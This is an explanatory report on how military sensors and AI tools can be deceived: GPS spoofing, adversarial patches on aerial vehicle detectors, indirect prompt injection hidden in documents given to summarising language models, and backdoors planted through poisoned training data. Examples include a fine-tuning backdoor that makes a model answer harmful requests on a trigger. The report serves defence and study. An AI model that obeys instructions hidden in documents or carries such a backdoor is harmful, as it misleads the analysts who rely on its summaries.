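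The laboratory's experimental satellite NTS-3 went into orbit on 12 August 2025 with about 100 experiments planned over a year, including Chimera, according to AFCEA's *Experimental Satellite Brings Lab Into GEO*. That article confuses Chimera with a microwave weapon of the same name; AFRL gives the full name elsewhere as Chips Message Robust Authentication. A scientist at the laboratory hoped to share the Chimera results with universities and international partners, but more than a year after launch, the laboratory does not appear to have published any from orbit. It is also unclear when ordinary GPS satellites might carry the markers. Albon (2025), in *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*, found that the Space Force was still weighing how to bring NTS-3 technology into satellites in production.

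| Scheme | Who can use it | Authenticates data | Authenticates ranging | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS M-code | Forces with keys | Yes | Yes | In service |
| Galileo OSNMA | Anyone | Yes | No | Operational since July 2025 |
| Galileo Signal Authentication Service | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| Chimera | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Planned for trial on NTS-3, no published result |

Even a "yes" in the ranging column means only that a satellite generated the code. An attacker may still have delayed it on its way to the receiver.

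### Physical checks

A rebroadcast signal that passes every cryptographic check still comes from a transmitter on a hill or a lorry, which leaves physical traces. The simplest trace to check is the signal's power. Genuine satellite signals arrive at a faint and fairly steady level. A drone that flies 10 kilometres changes its distance from a satellite 20,200 kilometres up by at most 0.05%, which hardly affects the power it receives. If the same flight halves its distance to a ground transmitter, the power it receives from that transmitter quadruples. A receiver can raise an alarm when the total power jumps or when the signals from all the apparent satellites grow stronger together. A careful spoofer who can track the drone will turn the power down as it approaches.

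Direction is harder to fake. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while one spoofing transmitter sends all its signals from the same place. Two antennas a distance D apart can reveal this, because a wave that arrives at angle θ to the line between them reaches one slightly before the other. With λ for the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal, the phase difference between the antennas is:

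phase difference = 2πD cos θ / λ

If signals that appear to come from eight satellites scattered overhead all produce the same phase difference, they almost certainly come from one transmitter. Some military antennas can also reshape their reception pattern so that they barely pick up anything from that transmitter's direction. To defeat the check, an enemy needs several transmitters in different places, synchronised to within billionths of a second. The size, weight and cost of such an antenna count against fitting it to a small drone.

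A receiver can also check a signal against its own clock. This works particularly well against meaconing, which shows up as a clock error. If the attacker's antenna is 20 kilometres from the target, the clock appears to jump by 67 microseconds. A small atomic clock drifts by less than one microsecond in an hour, so a receiver that has one can reject the jump as impossible. A cheap quartz clock gives a looser limit. The attacker can also jam the receiver first, until its clock could have drifted enough to explain the jump. A crew should therefore be wary of a position that returns after jamming.

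Unlike satellite receivers, radar and lidar transmit the pulses whose echoes they measure, so they can use challenge-response sensing. The sensor unpredictably varies the timing, frequency or shape of each pulse and accepts only an echo that matches the pulse it has just sent. It may also skip a pulse at random. Anything that looks like an echo of the missing pulse must have come from another transmitter.

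Randomly varying a radar's pulses defeats an attacker who transmits prepared pulses. It also prevents false objects that appear closer than the attacker, who would have to send the echo before the pulse arrived. But an aircraft can still record each pulse and send back a delayed copy with the right pattern. Because the attacker has to receive each pulse before copying it, the strength of the defence depends on how quickly the attacker can do this and reply.

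### Comparing sensors

Inertial sensors receive no signal from outside, so a radio spoofer cannot affect them directly. If the inertial position and the satellite position differ by much more than their normal errors would explain, one of them is wrong.

To put a number on "much more", engineers use the standard deviation, σ, a measure of the typical size of an error. Take one axis, say east to west, with a σ of 8 metres for the inertial estimate and 6 metres for the satellite reading. If the two errors are independent, the σ of the difference is √(8² + 6²) = 10 metres. Now suppose the two positions are 30 metres apart:

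(difference / σ)² = (30 / 10)² = 9

When both sensors are working normally and their errors follow a bell curve, this squared ratio stays below 3.84 in 95% of tests. Nine is well above that threshold, so the software rejects the satellite reading or alerts the operator. The smallest difference that would trigger this response is 19.6 metres.

Every threshold setting trades false alarms against undetected spoofing. At a 95% threshold, 5% of tests fail even when there is no attack. With one test a second, the crew would get a false alarm every 20 seconds on average and would soon switch the alarm off. Raising the threshold value to 25 cuts false alarms to about one in 20 days, but a spoofer can then shift the position by up to 50 metres in one step without being detected.

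A carry-off attack evades the test because each false reading that the software accepts also shifts the inertial estimate. With the errors above, the standard weighting moves the estimate 64% of the way towards each new satellite reading (8² divided by 8² + 6²). If the spoofer shifts the false position by 1 metre each second, the estimate follows closely enough that the gap the test measures settles at 1/0.64, or about 1.6 metres. The squared ratio from the drift alone is about 0.02, far below 3.84. After 800 seconds, the drone is 800 metres from where its software places it, but the gap is still 1.6 metres.

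The software can detect smaller drifts by averaging many gaps, because random errors tend to cancel but the spoofer's 1.6 metres is always in the same direction. Over n independent tests, the σ of the average falls to 10/√n metres, and the drift crosses the 95% line after about 157 tests, when the position is some 157 metres out. The attacker's best response is a slower drift. At 0.1 metres a second, detection takes over four hours, and the error by then is almost 1.6 kilometres. Few small drones can fly that long, but in this simplified model a spoofer with half an hour could choose a drift of about 0.3 metres a second and move the drone some 530 metres before averaging revealed the drift. Real inertial sensors also have small steady errors, which make a slow drift even harder to recognise.

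A more dependable remedy is to keep a separate position estimate that satellite readings never correct. But with cheap inertial sensors, this estimate can be off by hundreds of metres within minutes, so designers look for another outside reference, such as a camera that matches the ground against a stored map.

### How many sensors make a majority?

With several references, the software can take a vote. A system with 2f + 1 independent sensors can tolerate f false ones, because the f + 1 good sensors are still a majority. Tolerating one false sensor therefore takes three. If they put the drone at 100, 104 and 900 metres along its route, the middle value is 104, and the false reading has shifted the result by no more than the few metres of ordinary error. If two of the three were false and read 900 and 903, the middle value would be 900, a false position.

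Fewer sensors can still detect a fault. If two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the computer cannot tell which. An enemy who cannot outvote three sensors may therefore jam one and spoof another, so that the remaining two disagree and the computer cannot choose between them. The rule also assumes that a single trustworthy computer collects the readings. If several computers have to agree by exchanging unsigned messages, and a faulty one may send different values to different partners, tolerating f faulty computers requires 3f + 1 computers in total.

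Comparing sensors protects against false readings only to the extent that the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 10% chance of giving a false position on a given mission. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that two or more are false is 2.8%. If a single spoofer deceives all three whenever it deceives one, that chance is 10%, and the second and third sensors add no protection.

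Three satellite receivers on the same drone are close to this second case, and receivers for GPS, Galileo and another constellation are not much better when one transmitter can imitate all of them. The ships' instruments that all took their position from the same satellite receiver failed in the same way. A well-made decoy can also mislead quite different sensors together, such as a camera, a radar and a thermal imager. When a force counts votes, it should therefore count the separate things an enemy would have to fake, which are often far fewer than the sensors on board.

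### Signed images

An image reaching a headquarters may have passed through a drone link, an allied network and several analysts' computers, and someone could have replaced or altered it at any of these points. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes an open standard for recording an image's origin and later changes. Several camera makers have adopted it. The standard originated in publishing, but the method also suits reconnaissance images.

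When a camera that supports the C2PA standard takes a picture, it computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if even one pixel does. It puts the hash in a record with statements about the device, the time and perhaps the place, then signs the record with a private key stored in the camera. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed record of each change and links it to the previous record. A recipient verifies that a recognised authority issued the camera's certificate, checks the signature, and hashes the picture again. If the hashes match, the picture has not changed since the last signature. A force can sign a model's weights file in a similar way.

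A missing record proves little, because anyone can remove it and many programs do so by accident. A valid record can be trusted only as far as the camera protects its key and signing software. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its camera certificates after a photographer showed that a feature for combining exposures could make a camera sign a picture it had not taken. Similarly, if an enemy captures a drone and can extract its key or operate its camera, the signatures will be valid until the force notices the loss and revokes the certificate.

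Even when the hardware works, the signature covers whatever the camera recorded, including errors. If the drone's satellite receiver is 800 metres out, the camera signs the false coordinates along with the picture, and headquarters receives an authentic, unaltered image with the wrong location for the launcher. The signature proves which camera took the picture but not that the scene was real, so a photograph of an inflatable launcher also gets a valid signature.

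## How can input from a working sensor still fool the model?

A drone's camera may work perfectly and send a signed, unaltered picture of a real launcher, yet the detector may still report an empty field. The weakness is in how the model turns pixels into a label. An enemy who can study that calculation can look for a change to the scene that disrupts it far more than an accidental change of the same size would.

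### How tiny changes add up

An attacker can use the mathematics of training the other way round, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image to make the error large. In the notation used for training, where L measures the error (the loss), the attacker looks for the change d to image x that will:

maximise L(f(x + d; w), y), with no pixel changed by more than e

The limit e keeps the change too small for a person to notice. Nobody could try every possible d, but calculus offers a shortcut. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full e in whichever direction raises the loss:

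d = e · sign(∇ₓL)

This takes one step and about as much computing as training the model on one more image. In one of the paper's tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A very simple detector shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds the results to a constant, and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. A picture of a real launcher scores +3. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 that is about two and a half steps of brightness, which few people would see. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all of them push the same way:

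change in score = −10,000 × 0.0005 = −5

The score drops from +3 to −2, and the detector no longer reports the launcher. If the same small changes had gone in random directions, most would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the 5-point drop. A detector can therefore work well on a grainy picture and fail on one that looks cleaner.

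Real networks are not linear, but the 2014 paper argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation, but later evidence counts against it. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that a path in the attack's direction crosses more joins than a path in a random direction. The sum above still shows fairly well how small changes accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

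According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), raising the limit e makes the attack succeed more often but may make the change easier to see. But in results cited by *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate on a large set of photographs stayed between about 63% and 69% as e rose from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Attackers who want a higher error rate usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

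### From pixels to paint

To edit a drone's pixels one by one, an enemy would have to break into the network. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, points out that an enemy who had done so could also launch more destructive attacks. An enemy on the ground can instead put an adversarial patch in front of the camera, such as a sheet of printed vinyl on a vehicle's roof. The attacker can change the pixels as much as they like, but only within the small area the patch covers.

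To design one, a computer starts with a random pattern and pastes it onto the vehicles in hundreds of photographs. It runs the detector on the results and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains an object. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, minimised this sum:

highest objectness score + 0.01 × (unprintable colour) + 2.5 × (roughness)

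The colour term penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce, and the roughness term penalises sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. Before each run, the program resized the pattern, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, and varied its brightness and contrast so that the finished patch would not depend on one exact view.

The weight given to the roughness term, which smooths the patch's pattern, greatly affects how well the patch works. Woo and Lee (2026) varied this weight in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, using patches pasted into images digitally. With no smoothing, the patches cut objectness scores by 33%. A weight of 1 cut them by 81%, but a weight of 40 cut them by only 47% because the pattern had become almost a single colour.

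Printing limits a patch's colours more than most designers assume. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours about 46% less vivid than the ones requested. They then had a computer design patches using only colours their printer could produce. Surprisingly, this made the attack stronger against three of the six models of one type, though it was weaker against several others. They designed eleven more patches to find out why, but the results did not settle the question.

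Distance removes detail as well. In the simulation, a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground when the camera is about 40 metres up. A decal 2 metres wide, designed with 256 columns of colour, therefore reaches the model as about 36 columns of pixels.

A patch also has to work on frames its designer has never seen. To measure how much this lowers the success rate, Shrestha and colleagues designed separate patches for 24 individual frames and tested each on the frame it was made for. All 24 succeeded, even with printable colours. A single printable decal meant for every vehicle, height and angle succeeded on 41.7% of the same frames. The lower figure is the relevant one because an enemy rarely knows where the drone will be when it takes the picture.

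Some designers cover the whole vehicle instead, so that part of the pattern shows from every side. But a full camouflage scheme takes longer to apply than a decal, is harder to remove, and has to keep its colours under mud and dust.

### Tests on vehicles seen from above

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) tested patches as military camouflage for aeroplanes in satellite and aerial images. The team, which included Dutch defence ministry staff, scored the detector by average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the plane lowered average precision to 37.8%, whereas a patch of random noise of the same size left it at 94.0%. Patches beside the plane were much less effective, with average precision at 83.3%. The team added all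 the patches digitally. They expected printed ones to work about as well but did not test them.

Du and colleagues printed patches for three real cars and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a roof sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside the pattern. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector. The table gives the average fall in its objectness score.

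| Patch and place | Pasted in digitally | Printed | Random pattern, pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71% | 66–80% | 29% |
| Strips, side street | 81% | 25–57% | 22% |
| Roof, car park | 88% | 25–79% | 51% |

The strips did best on the computer and worst on the street. Woo and Lee plausibly suggest that this is because the strips work by altering the car's surroundings and so must be placed carefully, while a roof patch moves with the car. The results also varied widely between cars. In the car park, the same attack cut the blue car's score by 79% and the white car's by 25%.

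These reductions are serious because a detector that normally scores a car above 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5 will miss the car if its score falls to 0.3. However, Du and colleagues did not report testing a printed random pattern on the same roofs. In tests on the computer, random patterns lowered the scores by 22% to 51%, so some of the printed patches' effect may have come from simply covering part of the car.

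Woo and Lee's paper includes new digital experiments, but its physical results are those of Du and colleagues, whom the caption credits. The total numbers of video frames also match. The two papers therefore provide evidence from only one experiment with full-sized cars on the street, which used three cars.

Patches were less effective in a RAND test. Zhang and colleagues put printed patches on a Jeep and along its route, then filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detection models. The patches cut detection almost to zero when pasted in digitally. Printed patches caused errors at lower heights, such as detecting the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres). Du and colleagues' patches had an effect from twice that height. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the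 tests used different cameras, patches and detectors, and a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills rather than on height itself.

For each attack, Shrestha and colleagues also tested an ordinary decal of the same size and subtracted its success rate, a comparison that most earlier work lacked. Against four object detectors in simulation, the optimised decals never beat the ordinary one by more than 2.6 percentage points. They did better against models that label an image pixel by pixel, with a largest gain of almost 60 points, though that model found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal. Height also made a large difference. In views from almost directly overhead, against one pixel-labelling model that the attackers fully knew, the decal succeeded in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

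They then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from close up, so that each filled about as many pixels as a real vehicle would from the air. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. Zero successes do not prove a success rate of zero. The highest true rate that would still produce 21 failures in a row 5% of the time is:

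1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

So the test puts the rate below 13.3%, which does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation. If 12.1% were the true rate, 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The 13.3% limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial raises the limit to 35%. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying their limit to full-sized vehicles outdoors. The one success in the session came from closer up, at a simulated height below the minimum they had set.

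### How much this matters in war

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work suggests, largely because of the distances involved. Through the lens that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a 2-metre decal at 40 metres fills as many pixels as a 380-metre one at 25,000 feet. Reconnaissance aircraft carry longer lenses, so the patch could be smaller, but Zhang and colleagues still expect it would have to be at least the size of a football field, which would be practical only for something that rarely moves.

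One argument is that a patch meant to hide a vehicle from a detector would have to work on almost every frame. At 30 frames a second, a patch that succeeds 99% of the time would still let the detector see the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that each frame is an independent test of the patch. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

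Simpler methods may work just as well. In one test, software that identifies speakers by voice was 82% accurate on the original recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% with carefully computed, inaudible noise, 56% with plain static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison puts the computed noise at a slight disadvantage, because it came from a method built to fool transcription rather than speaker identification. But the result supports the point that an enemy with a simple method that works has little reason to use a sophisticated one.

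In the best-known battlefield example, satellite photographs from 2023 showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that such tyres make it hard for computer vision models to recognise a plane, and press reports linked this to missile seekers that compare the view ahead with a stored image. The tyres break up the aircraft's outline and change how it looks to a thermal camera. Using them requires no knowledge of the model or its gradients. There is no public evidence of whether they ever saved an aircraft.

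RAND's conclusion applies only to hiding targets from surveillance at a distance. The study left decoys for later work, although a pattern that makes a detector report launchers in empty fields could waste a great deal of analysts' time. A drone with a target lock also flies close to its target, and from 20 or 30 metres a decal fills far more of the picture. Keeping a model's details secret provides only limited protection. In another of RAND's experiments, on small images altered digitally, an attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and practised on a self-built substitute model, still cut it to 18%.

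RAND's argument is strong for high-altitude surveillance, where nets, decoys and tyres look like a better use of resources than printed patches. Too few tests have been published to tell whether this also holds for small drones at close range. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its SABER programme on the view that the operational risk to military AI is largely unknown.

### Defences and what they cost

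The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for each altered image. In symbols, training looks for weights that make this average small:

(1/n) Σ [ largest L(f(xᵢ + d; w), yᵢ) for any d within the limit e ]

Finding a damaging change d for each image takes several gradient steps. With ten steps per image, training needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The model also tends to become less accurate on ordinary images, and it is protected mainly against the kind of change it trained on. A model trained to resist faint noise may still miss a launcher with a bright patch on it.

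Retraining can work very well against an enemy's trick, but only after someone has noticed it. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a detector's score from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%.

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the model gives this label to a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the result, where:

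R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The attack on the simple detector above changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, so its length is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. That is about three times R, so the guarantee does not cover it. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each pixel by 0.5 has a length of 10, about thirty times R. More noise would give a larger R but make the copies harder for the model to recognise. The system also has to estimate p from samples. At 10 milliseconds per image, 1,000 noisy copies take ten seconds on one processor, and a drone may have passed the target by then. Like any stability rule, the guarantee does not ensure that the label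 is correct.

Patch-masking defences suit printed patches better. They cover one part of the image at a time and run the model again. If the masks are large enough and close enough together, at least one will cover the whole patch. A label that changes when one small area is covered is suspicious. A grid of 36 mask positions requires 36 runs per image, and checking every pair of positions adds another 630. Other versions try to find the patch by its unusual texture and paint over it. Shrestha and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that a decal with printable colours and little fine detail would be harder to find this way.

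Masking may also help less with hidden vehicles than with false labels. In the simulations, the decals mostly suppressed the part of the vehicle underneath them. Against one model, they removed 11.1% of the vehicle's visible pixels under the decal and only 1.9% elsewhere. A mask over the decal covers that same part, so the model recovers little of it.

An enemy has to do more to fool a system that combines different types of sensor. A printed pattern does nothing to a radar, and a radar reflector makes a bright spot that may prompt someone to send a camera. This requires extra sensors, which a cheap drone may be unable to carry, and software that copes when they disagree. RAND's example of getting this wrong is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road, and in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash the system changed its classification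 of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a military system keep following an object even while its sensors disagree about what the object is.

Another proposal is a cheaper kind of fusion that needs only one camera. The system resizes each image to several scales and runs a separate model at each. A patch tuned to one scale is unlikely to work at all of them, and the system can send the image to a person when the models disagree.

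DARPA tried to make research on attacks and defences more rigorous through GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme that ran from about 2020 to 2024. Researchers had often published defences that failed as soon as an attacker knew how they worked, so much of GARD's output was for testing defences properly. The programme produced Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, extended an open library of attack and defence code called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and released a set of photographs of printed patches in real places. DARPA passed the work on to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. These tools make it easier to discover that a defence does not work, but GARD did not produce a general defence that a force could install.

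### Instructions hidden in a document

The language model in a decision-support tool has a similar weakness, and exploiting it takes much less skill. The model receives its orders and the documents it summarises as one stretch of text. It learns from training which parts to obey, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will ignore instructions inside a document. This makes indirect prompt injection possible. Someone who can get a document into the collection can include an instruction to leave out reports of launchers near a certain village. The instruction can be in white type on a white page, so an analyst who opens the file sees nothing odd.

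An attacker who uses a document to fool the model doesn't need a copy of the model or its gradients. The document may also pass any signature check because it is authentic, for example a real report that the enemy expected someone to capture. If the model's summary leaves out one launcher, the omission is hard to spot because the summary reads as smoothly as a complete one.

Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, train models to ignore instructions inside it, and filter out suspicious phrases. These measures make the attack fail more often, but an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through. Limits outside the model are more dependable. If the summarising tool cannot send messages, change records or open other files, a hidden instruction can at worst produce a false summary. These limits also make the tool less useful, since much of the appeal of these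 systems is that they can act on what they read. Someone still has to check the summary against the documents, which uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

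## How can a model be given a hidden fault, and can inspection find it?

Painted patches and hidden instructions exploit a model that its developer trained honestly. An enemy who can alter the training data or the weights can instead plant a backdoor. If the backdoor is there before the force approves the model, comparing the deployed files with the approved ones won't reveal it, because both contain it. Inspectors have to look for it in the training data or the model itself.

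### Teaching a detector the wrong lesson

Suppose a contractor trains the drone's detector on 10,000 labelled images, some of them from public collections. An enemy slips 100 pictures of launchers into one of those collections. Each launcher has a small yellow square on its side, and each picture has the false label "lorry". Training still makes the average error small, but the average now has two parts:

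(1/n) × [ Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) over clean images + Σ L(f(xⱼ with square; w), "lorry") over poisoned images ]

One set of weights can make both sums small, because the clean images contain no yellow squares. To see why, take another simple detector with a threshold of zero, this time one that adds up weighted features instead of pixels. Let s be 1 if the square is in the picture and 0 if it is not. From the poisoned images, the detector learns a large negative weight for s:

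score = (total from ordinary features) − 8s

A launcher that scores +3 without the yellow square scores −5 with it, so the detector misses the launcher. On every clean image s is 0, so the detector decides exactly as it would have without the poisoning. Training can create a feature for yellow squares in a deep network that didn't start out with one.

The enemy can now paint yellow squares on real launchers. Testers cannot try every possible mark, because even a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

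This kind of attack goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Their road-sign classifier did well on ordinary test images but misclassified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor also persisted when they retrained the network for another task, which matters because developers often start from someone else's model.

Later attacks left fewer clues. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image has its correct label, so checking the labels doesn't expose the attack. Other attackers use something that already occurs in pictures, such as a red car, as the trigger, which means they have to change some labels but no pixels.

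An attacker with access to the finished model can leave the training data alone and edit the weights, or build a backdoor into the network's architecture. Kiribuchi and colleagues call an attack on the model itself model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning. A force that inspects only the training images will miss this kind of attack.

### A test with military vehicles

It is less clear how well data poisoning works on a military detector. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in *AutoDetect*. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used an existing attack called BadDet, which pastes a small patch into some of the training images and changes the labels in those images to one target class, here "military truck". They then measured how often the trained detectors mislabelled objects in patched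 test images as military trucks.

The table gives the highest success rate at each level of poisoning for YOLOv10, one of the two detectors. The F1 score combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are right.

| Training images poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
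| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

Against the other detector, YOLOv3, the attack's success rate reached 52.2% with 40% of the images poisoned, and the detector's F1 score fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. A buyer would probably notice a drop that large in an acceptance test. The original BadDet paper had reported better results on two larger sets of everyday photographs, with success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% at 30% poisoning.

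Even these modest success rates may overstate the effect of the patch, because the detectors also mistook vehicles in clean images for trucks, sometimes as often as in patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors by teaching the detector that cars and tanks in general look like trucks. The experiment therefore shows that bad labels can ruin a military detector, but not that a few marked images can plant a hidden fault in one. A subtler attack might succeed, and the data set was small, with mostly ground-level views.

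The same team also built AutoDetect, a method for finding the poisoned images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect averages the rebuilding error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, takes the highest average in the image, and compares it with the errors on a small set of images known to be clean (99 were enough for the military vehicles).

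Liezenga and colleagues report the results as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images and 0.970 on one of the everyday image sets, where its accuracy was 95%.

The practical value of this accuracy depends on how rare the poisoned images are. Suppose the method is right 95% of the time on clean and poisoned images alike, and 100 of the contractor's 10,000 images are poisoned. It will flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. Most of the flagged images are clean, but a person has to check only 590 images instead of 10,000.

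AutoDetect has more trouble with small patches. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, its AUC on everyday photographs was 0.503, rising to 0.632 when its squares were reduced to the same size. In Liezenga and colleagues' results, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning, the 39.4% in the table, although they doubt that such small patches can do much harm. If the patch really caused those errors, AutoDetect is weakest against one of the more effective versions of the attack.

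### Two hundred and fifty documents

The language model in the decision-support tool learns from far more data than any detector, much of it from public web pages that nobody has checked. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the plausible idea that this volume of data protects large models because a few bad pages would be lost among billions of good ones.

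The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the bigger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger, and then to produce gibberish.

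To measure gibberish, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

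Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen, rather than their percentage of the training data. If the attacker had needed a fixed percentage, the largest model would have required more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

In further tests, the team found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also planted a more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

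These results do not yet show that a model could be trained to leave launchers out of its summaries. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and the harmful-request backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which is usually harder for an outsider to reach than the web. In its account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier research had found backdoors in code and in safety behaviour harder to plant. The tests also did not include models larger than 13 billion weights, or show that the backdoors would survive a commercial model's safety training.

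Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting any document into the training set, not the number of documents needed, because someone who can place one page there can make it longer. That is a fair point about an attacker with one page, but an attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will collect now has less to write.

### Planted web pages

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages, already publishes on the scale that such an attacker would need. It has few human readers, so researchers suspect that it is aimed at search engines and the programs that collect text for language models. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, called the practice "LLM grooming" in 2025 and estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year.

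Some data poisoning involves no backdoor or trigger. The attacker tries to make a false claim look common enough for a model to repeat it to everyone. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) suggests that this can work. According to Reese and colleagues' summary of the study, poisoning 0.1% of the training text was enough to shift a model's stated beliefs, and the shift was still measurable after later training to make the model helpful and safe.

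Planted pages can also reach a model through retrieval. Many systems search the web or a document store when a user asks a question and pass the results to the model, so a false page can affect an answer on the day it appears, without any training. This is easier to fix than a false claim learned in training, because an administrator can block a website in minutes, while removing a claim from a model's weights may require retraining.

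Studies have reached different conclusions about how much the network has affected chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%, mostly on topics that reliable sources had barely covered. Much of the gap is probably because NewsGuard asked about claims that the network was already promoting.

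Thin coverage is a concern for military intelligence because an analyst may ask about a place that no reliable source has covered, such as a village near the front.

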